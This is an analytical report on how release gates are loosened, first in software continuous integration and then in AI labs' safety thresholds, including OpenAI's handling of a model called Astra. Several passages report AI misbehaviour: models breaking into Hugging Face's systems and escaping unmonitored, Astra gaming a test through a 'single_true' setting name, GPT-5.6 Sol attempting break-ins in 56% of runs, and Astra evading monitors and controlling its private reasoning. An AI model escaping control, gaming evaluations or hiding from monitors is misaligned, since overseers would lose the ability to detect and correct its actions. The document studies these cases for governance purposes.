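A team whose build fails can also loosen the gate instead of fixing the build. Software teams have had this option for decades, and researchers have measured how they use it, mostly in continuous integration. In this practice, developers merge their changes into a shared version of the program at least once a day. After each change, a server builds the program and runs the automatic tests, and a failure should block the change until somebody fixes it.

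### Tests that fail at random

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, perhaps because a network is slow or because two parts of the program finish in an unpredictable order. *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reported that about 1.5% of all test runs at Google gave a flaky result and that almost 16% of the company's tests were flaky to some degree. Google worked hard to remove flaky tests, but new ones appeared about as fast as engineers fixed old ones.

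Even a 1.5% rate of false failures is a problem when a gate requires every test to pass. An average Google project had about 1,000 tests, so Micco expected around 15 false failures per run. If these occur independently, a project with no bugs would pass every test less than once in three million runs.

Engineers therefore learn that a test failure usually doesn't indicate a bug. When a test at Google went from passing to failing, it was a flaky test about 84% of the time. If all of those failures were false alarms, an engineer who dismissed every new failure would be right about five times in six. Micco writes that people quite commonly ignored real failures in flaky tests, and compares them to pilots who ignored an alarm on Boeing 737s.

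When a test sometimes fails without a real bug, teams usually run it again. Google let engineers mark such a test as flaky, after which it reported a failure only if it failed three times in a row. This removes most false alarms, but it can also hide real bugs. If a new bug crashed the program in half of all runs, the test would report it only one time in eight. Even if the bug appeared every time, a 15-minute test would need 45 minutes to report it.

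Rerunning failed builds can become a habit even where the rules forbid it. The guidelines for OpenStack, a cloud computing platform, prohibit in capital letters rerunning a failed build just to see whether it fails again. *Repeated Builds During Code Review* (Maipradit, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined ten years of OpenStack code reviews. Of the 41,868 reviews with a failed build, 55% included at least one rerun of unchanged code. Only 42% of the rerun versions eventually passed. The developers who answered a small survey knew that reruns were expensive but often requested them anyway.

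*Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (Ge and Zhang, 2026) collected almost five million builds from 1,960 open-source Java projects. Developers chose to rerun only about 1.1% of them, and about two-thirds of those included a job that both passed and failed. This newer evidence makes reruns look more sensible. But more than 10,000 builds needed at least two reruns before a result changed, and some needed 20. A pass on the fourth try could mean that the test is unreliable or that the program has an intermittent fault. The developer can't tell which without investigating, but is no longer under pressure to investigate once the build passes.

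Developers can also easily leave a shared test for someone else to repair. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Cross-Project Flakiness* that 55% of the OpenStack projects using OpenStack's main testing system had flaky builds of a kind that also affected other projects. One test failed at random 201 times across 16 projects, and developers suspected a change in outside software that all 16 relied on.

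### Disabled tests and silenced warnings

A developer can also disable a failing test. Kim, Yang and colleagues, in *How Disabled Tests Manifest in Test Maintainability Challenges?*, tracked 3,017 disabled tests in 15 large open-source Java systems between 2015 and 2020. Developers re-enabled 30% of them and deleted 28%, while 41% were still disabled at the end of the period. Re-enabled tests had typically been off for about 39 days, and those still disabled for more than two years.

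Kim and colleagues then examined a sample to find out why developers had disabled the tests. In 40% of cases, developers disabled the test to hide a failure. This group included 42 flaky tests, and developers re-enabled only seven of them. Some tests stayed disabled even after someone had fixed the bug that made them fail.

Disabling a test is sometimes reasonable. Some disabled tests check features that no longer exist, and a team halfway through rebuilding a feature may need to switch off its tests for a while. But of 62 tests that developers disabled while working on new or improved features, they re-enabled only 30.

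Suppressed warnings build up in a similar way. A static analyser checks code for likely mistakes without running it, and developers can suppress its warnings by adding comments to the code. In *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted 7,357 suppressions in 46 Python projects. In the ten projects they studied closely, the number tended to keep rising, and 50.8% of the suppressions no longer affected any warning because developers had fixed the problem or it had disappeared, but the comment was still there.

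These leftover suppressions can hide warnings about code that someone writes later, because a suppression can cover a whole file. Hu and colleagues identified 59 cases in which this had probably happened by accident, hiding at least 184 warnings. Many of the suppressed warnings concerned style, such as variable names, so these figures are better evidence of how exceptions accumulate than of how dangerous they are. The figures also leave out suppressions in configuration files, which, according to *Quieting the Static* (2023), usually cover a larger group of warnings than a comment in the code does.

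### Gates that nobody watches

Practitioners call it "continuous integration theatre" when teams have the tools but don't really follow the practice. Felidré, Furtado and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration Theater*, looked for signs of it in 1,270 open-source projects, using data from 2012 to 2016. In 85% of the projects, at least one broken build took more than four days to fix.

This result is less damning than it sounds. Felidré and colleagues chose the four-day threshold because about a quarter of the repairs in their sample took at least that long. If every broken build had a one-in-four chance of a slow repair, a project with only seven broken builds would have an 87% chance of at least one. The differences between projects are more informative. Builds stayed broken for an average of 20 days in very small Java projects and two days in large ones. Felidré and colleagues suggest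 that large projects have more people to make repairs and more users to notice faults.

Some gates hardly run. In *Continuous integration in a social-coding world* (2015), 45% of the 206 projects that had set up a popular testing service had no builds on record with it. Other gates run, but people overrule them or stop reading the results. *Beyond the YAML File* (2026) quotes a reviewer who merged a change despite a failure on one operating system, which the reviewer called "unrelated". On the same project, a reviewer was happy to remove a check of how much of the program the tests covered, saying "I have not looked at the results in years". Both decisions may have been sensible, but the coverage check had stopped working as a gate long before anyone proposed removing it.

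A check can also pass without testing everything it was meant to test. *RTj* (2019) reports that 23 of 67 popular Java projects had tests that passed without executing some of the lines meant to check the result. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (2026) describes software that skipped some checks on builds it classified as unsafe to test. In four runs, which may have had some builds in common, it skipped checks on 144 of 895 broken builds and 1 of 972 acceptable ones. If a gate counts skipped checks as passes, the checks it wrongly counts will mostly be on broken builds.

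The code that reads the results can also be wrong. *Who Approved This?* (2026) reports that at a financial technology startup, a developer reran a failed test and the merging script then read the wrong status. It recorded four failing changes as passing and merged them. The test depended on the date and was also failing on the main version, so the four changes may have been fine, but the script would have merged them even if the test had found a serious fault.

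AI coding agents increase the number of changes that need checking. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) studied 9,427 agent-written changes from before August 2025. Occasional contributors were more likely than a project's core developers to merge these changes without running any checks, although they presumably knew the code less well.

*Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) reports a more reassuring result from an earlier comparison of 9,704 changes by the same research team. Changes made with an agent's help more often added tests, while changes with no sign of an agent more often modified or deleted existing ones. This is some evidence that agents don't pass tests mainly by removing them. It doesn't show that the gates got stricter, because an agent that writes both the code and the test can make the same mistake in each.

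### Approval boards

Many companies also require approval from a change advisory board, a group from outside the team, before a change is released. *Streamlining change approval*, from the software delivery research programme DORA, reports no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with a lower rate of failed changes, though it was associated with slower delivery.

DORA also found support for an explanation of how heavy approval can increase risk. A team that has to wait for a board's approval releases less often, so each release contains more changes. If each change has a 2% chance of containing a fault, a release with 50 changes has a 64% chance of containing at least one. When something breaks, the team has to work out which of the 50 changes caused it.

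These findings are correlations, and companies with fragile systems may have adopted boards because so many of their changes failed, which could hide a real benefit. But some boards seem to block very little. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes a UK regulator's finding that boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that at some firms the board rejected no changes in 2019. A strict board might also approve nearly everything if teams have learned not to submit bad changes. An outsider who sees only the approvals can't distinguish that board from one that approves whatever it gets.

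Forrester's *The New Change Management* is more favourable to review in general. It also finds no benefit from sending every change to a board, but reports that effective change management is strongly correlated with services staying available. It argues that companies go wrong by applying heavy procedures to low-risk changes.

DORA's warning that people far removed from a change may not understand what it will do is relevant to proposals to let outsiders control an AI release gate. Assessors who spend four months inside a laboratory studying a few models are in a much better position than a board that reads a form. A regulator that had to approve every small update to a chatbot would be more like the board, and would probably soon approve most updates without a close look.

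### CrowdStrike's faulty update

Sometimes a gate runs on every release but checks the wrong thing. CrowdStrike sells security software that operates deep inside Windows. The Hacker News (2024) reports that an update the company sent out on 19 July 2024 crashed millions of Windows devices around the world.

The update was a file of patterns that tells the software what suspicious activity to look for. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), an automatic validator checked such files on the assumption that the software would supply 21 values to compare with the patterns, but the software supplied only 20. Nobody had noticed, because all the earlier files and tests had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard matches anything, so the software never needed the missing value.

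One of the patterns released on 19 July required a specific value in that position. The validator approved the pattern. The software then tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its data, and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike had a stricter gate that could have limited the damage. The company released new versions of the software itself in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike treated the pattern files as configuration data instead of code and sent them out without this staging.

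CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company based its decision to release the file on a stress test from March, its trust in the validator, and the success of four earlier files of the same type. None of those four releases had tested the 21st value. Even if each had been a fair trial, four successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 53%.

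CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected only the computers that had not yet received it. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of computers were back online. The company has since added checks on the number of values, tests that put a specific value in every position, and a staged release of pattern files, starting with a canary.

### One reasonable exception at a time

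Suppose a failed check takes two hours to investigate, 16% of failures are real, and a real fault, if released, would later take the team ten hours to repair. If the team ignores the failure, it can expect to spend 1.6 hours on repairs, so ignoring it looks slightly better than investigating. If users would also lose 100 hours to the fault, the total expected loss is 17.6 hours, but the team bears only 1.6 of them.

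The same calculation can justify rerunning a test, disabling it, suppressing a warning or merging despite a failed check. A false block delays the team today, while a false pass takes up someone else's time later and may never be traced to the exception. Exceptions also remove evidence of the harm they do, since a disabled test can't fail when the code breaks.

By the same calculation, the team could make the gate stricter in practice, without changing any rules, by repairing its unreliable tests. If half of all failures were real, ignoring one would lose the team an expected five hours, so investigating would be the better choice.

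The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar drift in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, and the design did not allow for such damage. Each time the shuttle came back safely, engineers and managers became more willing to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. CrowdStrike similarly treated four earlier successes as evidence about a danger it had not tested, but NASA's engineers could see the damage, while CrowdStrike didn't know about the missing value.

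### What keeps a gate working

Google uses a tool that quarantines a test once it becomes too flaky, removing it from the gate and filing a bug report so that developers can repair it. Developers can then trust the remaining failures more, though Micco admits that quarantine can easily hide a real fault in the program.

A quarantined test needs an owner and an expiry date, or it may never be re-enabled. In Kim and colleagues' data, the tests that developers re-enabled typically came back in under six weeks, so a limit of two or three months would leave time for most ordinary repairs. After that, the owner would have to fix the test, delete it or give a reason for an extension.

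Some tools look for forgotten exceptions. A rule from the software company SonarSource flags any skipped test that has no comment explaining why. A proposal by Archie Cobbs, quoted by Joelsson (2025) in *RFR*, would make the Java compiler warn about suppressions that don't suppress anything.

Speed helps too, because people have less reason to avoid a quick check. A common rule of thumb is that a build should take no more than ten minutes, and 84% of the projects with timing data in Felidré and colleagues' study never exceeded that. DORA recommends making the normal process fast and reliable enough for emergency changes, so that a team doesn't need a separate route with weaker checks. Maipradit and colleagues suggest rerunning only the jobs that failed and imposing a delay on developers who keep requesting reruns.

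A gate is also harder to neglect if the software enforces it. On the startup's protected branches, the parts of its code with the strictest rules, editing a change after it was approved cancelled the approval. This happened to 84 of 332 changes, and 83 of those were approved again before they were merged. Of the 106 cancellations, 29 were needless because the developer had only brought the change up to date with the main version. The rule seems to have been bearable because a second approval takes a reviewer little time. Eslamimehr's signed manifest works in a similar way, but a new approval there requires a complete evaluation, so people would be more tempted to make exceptions.

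Teams sometimes have good reasons to loosen a gate, and they can measure what they give up. Micco, in *Advances in Continuous Integration Testing @Google*, describes a plan to stop running every test that a change might affect. Only 1.23% of tests had found a breakage in a month's sample, so most runs seemed wasteful. Engineers used past results, with flaky tests removed, to count how many real breakages different ways of skipping tests would have missed. They also proposed giving release teams the estimated chance that the skipped tests would pass. This is much better than dropping whichever test is blocking a release, although a month of results is weak evidence about tests that guard against rare and serious faults.

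A company could also publish how many failed checks it overrides each month. Managers would notice a rising number, as they notice a service using up its error budget, and could ask whether the tests or the team needed attention. The argument for this is mostly common sense, but publishing the number would at least leave a record. Kim and colleagues often found no mention of permanently disabled tests in a project's issue tracker, and had to build software to count them.

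### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Most of these studies cover open-source projects, which seldom face the commercial pressure of a large AI launch. They measure how often people bypass the gates, but most don't measure the resulting harm. The failures themselves differ even more from those in AI releases.

When CrowdStrike's release gate failed, computers crashed around the world. The company could examine a crashed machine, trace the fault to one value in one file, and test the repair. It then tightened the gate because the failure was obvious to everyone. Such corrections limit how far software gates weaken. Misuse of an AI model is much easier to miss, so its developer could count a harmful release as another success and feel safer about making the next exception.

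Ordinary software is repeatable enough that a test with inconsistent results is usually faulty. A language model's answers vary by chance, so an evaluation can pass one day, fail the next, and still be working correctly. If a model gives dangerous help in 3 of 100 attempts, those three answers are what the evaluators were looking for. Rerunning the test until it passes, or quarantining it as flaky, would hide them.

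Faults in a model are harder to trace as well. When a test breaks at Google, engineers can search recent changes for the one responsible and undo it. Training changes numbers throughout a model, so there may be no single change to undo. A team that can't find the cause can more easily argue that the test is wrong.

AI laboratories do have one advantage over software teams. Google ran about 150 million tests a day, and its engineers saw false alarms constantly. A laboratory releases a major model far less often, so senior people can study each failure and have less chance to get used to ignoring failures. But a false block might delay a laboratory by weeks and cost it many millions of dollars, while a software team would lose a few minutes or hours. The pressure on an AI gate is therefore likely to fall on a few large decisions, such as whether to move a threshold or accept a more generous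 reading of a test.

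## How laboratories have set, moved and reinterpreted thresholds

A company can keep a threshold from stopping a launch by setting it high at the start, moving it later, or deciding what its wording means once a model gets close. None of these requires cheating on a test or overriding a gate, and laboratories have already made several such decisions. Any of them can also be an honest response to new evidence, so it helps to look at both the reason a company gave and when it gave it.

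### How companies choose a threshold

A model reaches Google DeepMind's cybersecurity threshold if it provides "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. It reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful security flaws. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, find that companies have set such thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification. They think the Google DeepMind and OpenAI thresholds describe roughly the same harm. But Google DeepMind's threshold depends on effects in the world, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, so a model could reach one and not the other.

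A threshold's wording can also leave some risks uncovered. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls OpenAI's High cyber threshold vague and warns that a model could make human hackers much more capable well before it automates their work.

Laboratories also choose what to compare a model with. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches High in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Because the year is fixed, small gains from successive models add up. If a novice had a 2% chance of success in 2021 and each of five later models adds four percentage points, the fifth model is 20 points above the 2021 baseline but only four above its predecessor. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI's cyber thresholds specify no such baseline.

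To apply these sentences to a real model, OpenAI gives some of its tests an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have reached the level described. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how OpenAI chose these scores for High capability in biology.

| Test | Source of the threshold | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
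| Virology troubleshooting | Estimated 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 80th percentile of 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | The experts' most common answer to each question | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 80th percentile of 12 scientists with PhDs | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

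OpenAI counts three of the four as above the threshold and treats Astra as High. In the third test, the result depends entirely on how OpenAI counts refusals. Counting them as correct is the cautious choice, because a model that refuses a question may well know the answer, and a criminal might get around the refusal.

A comparison with experts gives the number a clear meaning, but it doesn't show that danger begins at the 80th percentile rather than the 50th or 95th. With only 12 scientists, the 80th percentile also depends on the scores of one or two people.

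The Critical threshold in biology is even harder to turn into a score. OpenAI tests whether Astra can predict the results of unpublished experiments, for example how well particular bat coronaviruses enter cells with different mammals' receptors. It admits that setting thresholds for these tests is difficult, and for three of the four it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. This process set the threshold for the coronavirus test at 0.75, and Astra's best score was 0.45. Astra was also below the threshold on the other three tests, so a moderate error in the thresholds would probably not have changed the verdict, though it could for a later model.

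Anterola and colleagues would rather start from the harm. For each kind of attack, they estimate the number of attempts a year *N*, the chance *P* that an attempt succeeds and the damage *h* from a success, with and without AI. Adding up the differences gives the extra harm, which they adjust for how the company releases the model:

extra harm = *s* × Σ (*N*₁*P*₁*h*₁ − *N*₀*P*₀*h*₀).

The subscript 1 means with AI and 0 means without it. The factor *s* is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the company's servers, lower if access is restricted, and possibly higher if the company publishes the weights.

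Anterola and colleagues take worldwide damage from cybercrime to be about $500 billion a year. If a model increased successful attacks by 1%, a public release would cause $5 billion in extra harm. If restricted access had an *s* of 0.1, the extra harm would be $0.5 billion. A limit of $1 billion would block the public release and allow the restricted one. This makes the reasoning behind a threshold much easier to check, but the inputs are uncertain. The estimate of worldwide damage has a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, so the same 1% could represent between $1 billion and $10 billion. They chose the other inputs to illustrate the method, and for biology they found too little evidence to propose a number.

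### A model with no threshold to cross

Anthropic's May 2025 policy named cyber operations as a capability that might need stronger safeguards but set no threshold for it. Anthropic said the right threshold was not yet clear and further evidence might show that stronger safeguards were unnecessary, for example because the same abilities help defenders. It promised to keep testing and to decide in a later version of the policy.

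Anthropic never decided how to treat cyber operations in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the references to them without explaining why. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these risks were unlikely to lead to catastrophe. The same month, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having High cybersecurity capability.

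Anterola and colleagues compare two later models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 triggered the High level, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on the same test but triggered nothing, because Anthropic had no cyber threshold. Anthropic could still restrict such a model, and it went on testing for cyber ability, but it had not committed to any particular response if the results were alarming.

This puts the company with the written rule at a disadvantage. It has to build safeguards, explain them and perhaps delay a launch, while a rival with a stronger model can decide case by case. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a common minimum that every company would measure the same way, though any could set a stricter one. They think this is feasible around OpenAI's High level. It isn't yet feasible at the Critical level, which has no cybersecurity equivalent at Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

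### Moving the line

Anthropic's old policy had two thresholds for automated AI research. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. It would reach the higher one if it dramatically accelerated AI progress, which Anthropic interpreted as fitting two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. Version 3.0 of the policy keeps only the higher threshold.

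Anthropic's old rule required it to explain how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing its own goals once the model could replace a junior researcher. The company can now wait until progress has doubled in speed. A new category for sabotage by models with extensive access to sensitive systems covers part of the gap. For models in this category, Anthropic promises to describe their abilities and the monitoring it has in place.

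Anthropic justified the overall rewrite partly by arguing that the burden of meeting a threshold's requirements had discouraged it from declaring the threshold crossed. Removing the nearer threshold solves that problem but also removes an early warning. Staff can test whether a model can do a junior researcher's job before they rely on it, but unless they trust a forecast, they can confirm that research has doubled in speed only after it has started to accelerate.

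Companies also set different thresholds for acceleration. A model that tripled the speed of progress would cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's, which is fivefold. However, the two companies measure from different baselines, and OpenAI also treats a superhuman research agent as an earlier warning sign.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its framework. The first version had set a Critical threshold for persuasion, which a model would reach if it could produce content powerful enough to move almost anyone to act. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would deal with political manipulation through its usage policies. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi found this unconvincing and argued that the need for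 a wider response from society did not excuse OpenAI from doing its own part.

OpenAI's escape clause lets the company loosen its requirements in response to a rival, but it must do so publicly and share information showing that its safeguards are still stronger than the rival's.

Rivals' conduct can also affect a decision less visibly. Under the framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group must consider the risk that other companies' models already create when it judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough. None of the conditions on the public clause expressly applies to this step, so the group could become more lenient as the industry does, without OpenAI announcing that it had changed a requirement. OpenAI's published case for releasing Astra does not rely on rivals, so this is a weakness in the text that OpenAI is not known to have abused.

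### "In conjunction with"

A company can also reinterpret its framework without changing the text. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. If so, OpenAI might have violated California's SB 53, which requires it to follow that framework. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI rejected the accusation but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

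The dispute concerns one row of a table in the framework. For a model with High cyber capability, the safeguards column includes protection against misalignment (behaviour that goes against what the developer intended) before large-scale use inside the company. That entry contains no exception. The next column describes the risk that a model with this capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction) might escape OpenAI's controls.

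OpenAI reads the phrase to mean that the extra safeguards are necessary only if a model has both abilities. This makes some sense, because a model that can't act alone for long is much less likely to evade its monitors.

The framework's text fits the Midas Project's reading better. The condition appears in the description of the risk, not in the list of safeguards. The framework also has no threshold for long-range autonomy, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell when the condition was met. A separate table on long-range autonomy includes a report on misalignment safeguards whenever a model is High in *any* tracked area. But that table lists only "potential" responses, so OpenAI could also argue that the report is optional.

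OpenAI's timing is harder to defend than its interpretation. OpenAI says it clarified its intent in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex, but by then it had already decided to release the model. Clarifying its intent a few months earlier would have let people object to the rule before it affected a product.

The same safeguard came up again in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its protections against misalignment for large-scale internal use. The wording is again open to argument, because the models were running a cybersecurity test, which is not obviously "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI's monitoring at the time concentrated on staff use and major training runs, which the company considered the riskiest. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its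 safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the chief scientist, Pachocki, said nobody was monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated it. So even a broad reading of the rule might not have covered the activity that caused the harm.

### When the tests run out

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired two of the tests it had used to identify High cyber capability because they were saturated, and it was considering retiring two of the four biology tests in the table above.

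Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. The benchmark tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, into working attacks. Astra may have relied partly on memory. In one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. The new version will eventually have the same problem, because later models will learn about these flaws too.

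Saturation mainly prevents a company from using an evaluation to clear a model. A model that fails an easy version of a dangerous task probably can't do the hard version. If the model passes the easy version every time, the company still doesn't know whether the model can do the hard one, so the company can't rule the danger out.

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if the company couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as High as a precaution while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached that level. This approach puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a safety case does. It adds little burden if the next set of safeguards is ready. The Midas complaint shows that a company can accept the higher rating and still dispute which safeguards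 come with it.

A laboratory that changes its tests can choose easier ones. OpenAI replaced two of its three tests for Critical biology while it was assessing Astra, although it says it had begun this work earlier. One retired test asked the model to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target. Some unfinished versions of Astra inferred that only one answer was right because the name of a setting in the test environment included "single_true", which is a good reason to replace the test. OpenAI also reported results from the old tests one last time, and Astra was below both the old and new thresholds, so the switch did not change its rating.

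For cybersecurity, OpenAI relied heavily on experts, who gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. Astra found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack. It also took control of an operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

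Irregular, an outside company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI gave the Critical rating even though its threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". It could have argued that one browser and one operating system are not many, and pointed to Irregular's results. The decision is some of the best evidence that human judgement can make a threshold stricter than its wording requires.

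The rating may have been less unwelcome to OpenAI than it looks, though. Fortune reports that the company regards sales of cyber defence as a crucial source of revenue. Customers who want the best tool for finding security flaws may see a Critical rating in cybersecurity as a recommendation, though they would not see one for biological weapons that way.

### What OpenAI did about Astra

The Astra case is the clearest test so far of a clause requiring a company to stop. OpenAI's April 2025 framework required the halt to last until the company had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. The framework described the safeguards for High models in an appendix but deferred the Critical standard.

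On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists new controls, including isolated test environments and restricted network access. The company paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced or did |
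|---|---|
| 7 August | Could not rule out Critical capability, and paused Astra work that fell short of the new controls |
| 18 August | Many Astra jobs were still paused, some training and testing met the requirements, the largest planned training run was on hold, and a rewrite of the framework was planned |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
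| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

Some of the delay came from the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had already stopped certain training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after it. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the later delay came from the Astra rating and how much from repairs the attack had made necessary.

By the time of release, OpenAI had set two requirements for a model at this level. The safeguards had to stop malicious users from developing attacks on hardened critical systems, and had to detect and contain harmful actions the model took by itself. The second requirement also applied inside the company. OpenAI encrypted Astra's saved checkpoints, monitored all its tool use, and introduced alignment tests that could block staff from using a new version. Staff access was limited at first.

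### Did the gate work?

OpenAI slowed its work on the basis of a strong suspicion, more than three weeks before it gave the formal rating. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as a requirement of the framework. OpenAI wrote that the stricter security in its research environments had brought "great cost and delays", so the policy did have an effect.

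It also held back much of the ability that had led to the rating. In a test of legitimate security work, the standard version of Astra completed 2.4% of the requests to build a demonstration attack, compared with 92% when Astra had the access that OpenAI gives to vetted defenders. OpenAI also accepted that the safeguards would annoy customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

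On this view, the clause worked as intended. It called for a halt only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI specified them, and development continued.

A sceptic would first note that OpenAI's framework includes the words "halt further development", yet OpenAI never announced a stop to all work on Astra. From the first day, it allowed any work that met the new controls to continue. In September, OpenAI described a Critical rating as requiring "stronger safeguards during development and before release". The framework contains this rule too, but it is looser than a halt.

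The order of events also supports the sceptic's view. OpenAI restarted the large training run four days before it formally rated Astra Critical, and it announced the rating together with its conclusion that the safeguards were good enough. It therefore never had a model that was officially both Critical and under-protected, the situation the halt clause was written for. OpenAI, which wanted to release Astra, also wrote the missing standard after it had seen the model, then decided that it had met that standard.

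OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber capability was the same in September as in April 2025, so it goes too far to say that OpenAI rewrote the threshold to fit Astra. But OpenAI did decide under pressure what "halt" meant and what the Critical standard contained, both of which the old text had left open.

The halt clause itself probably had little effect. OpenAI published a list of new controls in the same post as its first warning, so any halt could have ended almost immediately. The weeks of delay came from moving work into environments that met those controls, under the framework's separate rule on safeguards during development. The case therefore shows that a framework can help slow a company for about a month when the safeguards could be put in place quickly. It is much weaker evidence of what OpenAI would have done if the safeguards had been two years away, the situation that worried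 Karnofsky at Anthropic.

The judgement that the safeguards were sufficient is also hard to check. The framework directs OpenAI to choose a way of measuring each safeguard and a threshold for how well it must work. The public summary for Astra gives many results but not those thresholds. For example, four outside teams found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. In its own searches, OpenAI had access to the model's private reasoning and found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing attacks, and it added protections against them. A reader can't tell how many such discoveries, or how serious, would have delayed the release.

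OpenAI tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the hardest tasks of the kind involved in the Hugging Face attack, giving them an opportunity to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56% of runs, and Astra in none. But Astra was harder to monitor. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded at sabotage without being caught. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra could follow instructions about how to write its private reasoning in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This ability might help a model hide what it is doing. The institute had limited time and did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

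OpenAI had made detecting harmful actions one of its two requirements for a Critical model, and it released Astra knowing that detection had become harder. It may have been right that better behaviour outweighed weaker monitoring, but it has not published a level of monitorability below which it would have withheld Astra.

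## What happens when a gate says no

A company that fails its own model can usually override the result and release the model, or bypass the gate. It can also give its testers so little time that they are unlikely to find anything. The model then passes, and the record may look the same as one from a thorough test.

### Who can overrule a failed gate

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's abilities and safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest stronger ones or a more limited release. The chief executive, or a designee, then decides and may accept whatever risk remains. The leaders can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster", or hold up a launch by refusing to finish its review.

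The same leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and decide whether to reappoint them. They also choose the chair, who makes the final decision when the group needs one. A member who regularly opposed launches might not get a second term. But the group does make the final decision on some narrower questions, such as whether the framework covers a particular model when this is unclear.

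The board of directors can reverse the chief executive's decision or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. But the framework doesn't expressly require the leaders to tell the committee when they reject the group's advice. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so one of them could notice that a launch went against the recommendation. Such a launch would not in itself violate the framework, which allows the leaders to reject the advice.

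OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework prohibits deploying a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. This looks stricter, but for details of who decides, the framework refers readers to the same appendix, which lets the leaders accept risk. A chief executive who disagreed with the advisory group could therefore conclude that the risk was acceptable, and the model would pass on paper with no need to record an exception.

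The rewrite that OpenAI began in August may change these rules. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that most of the old document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

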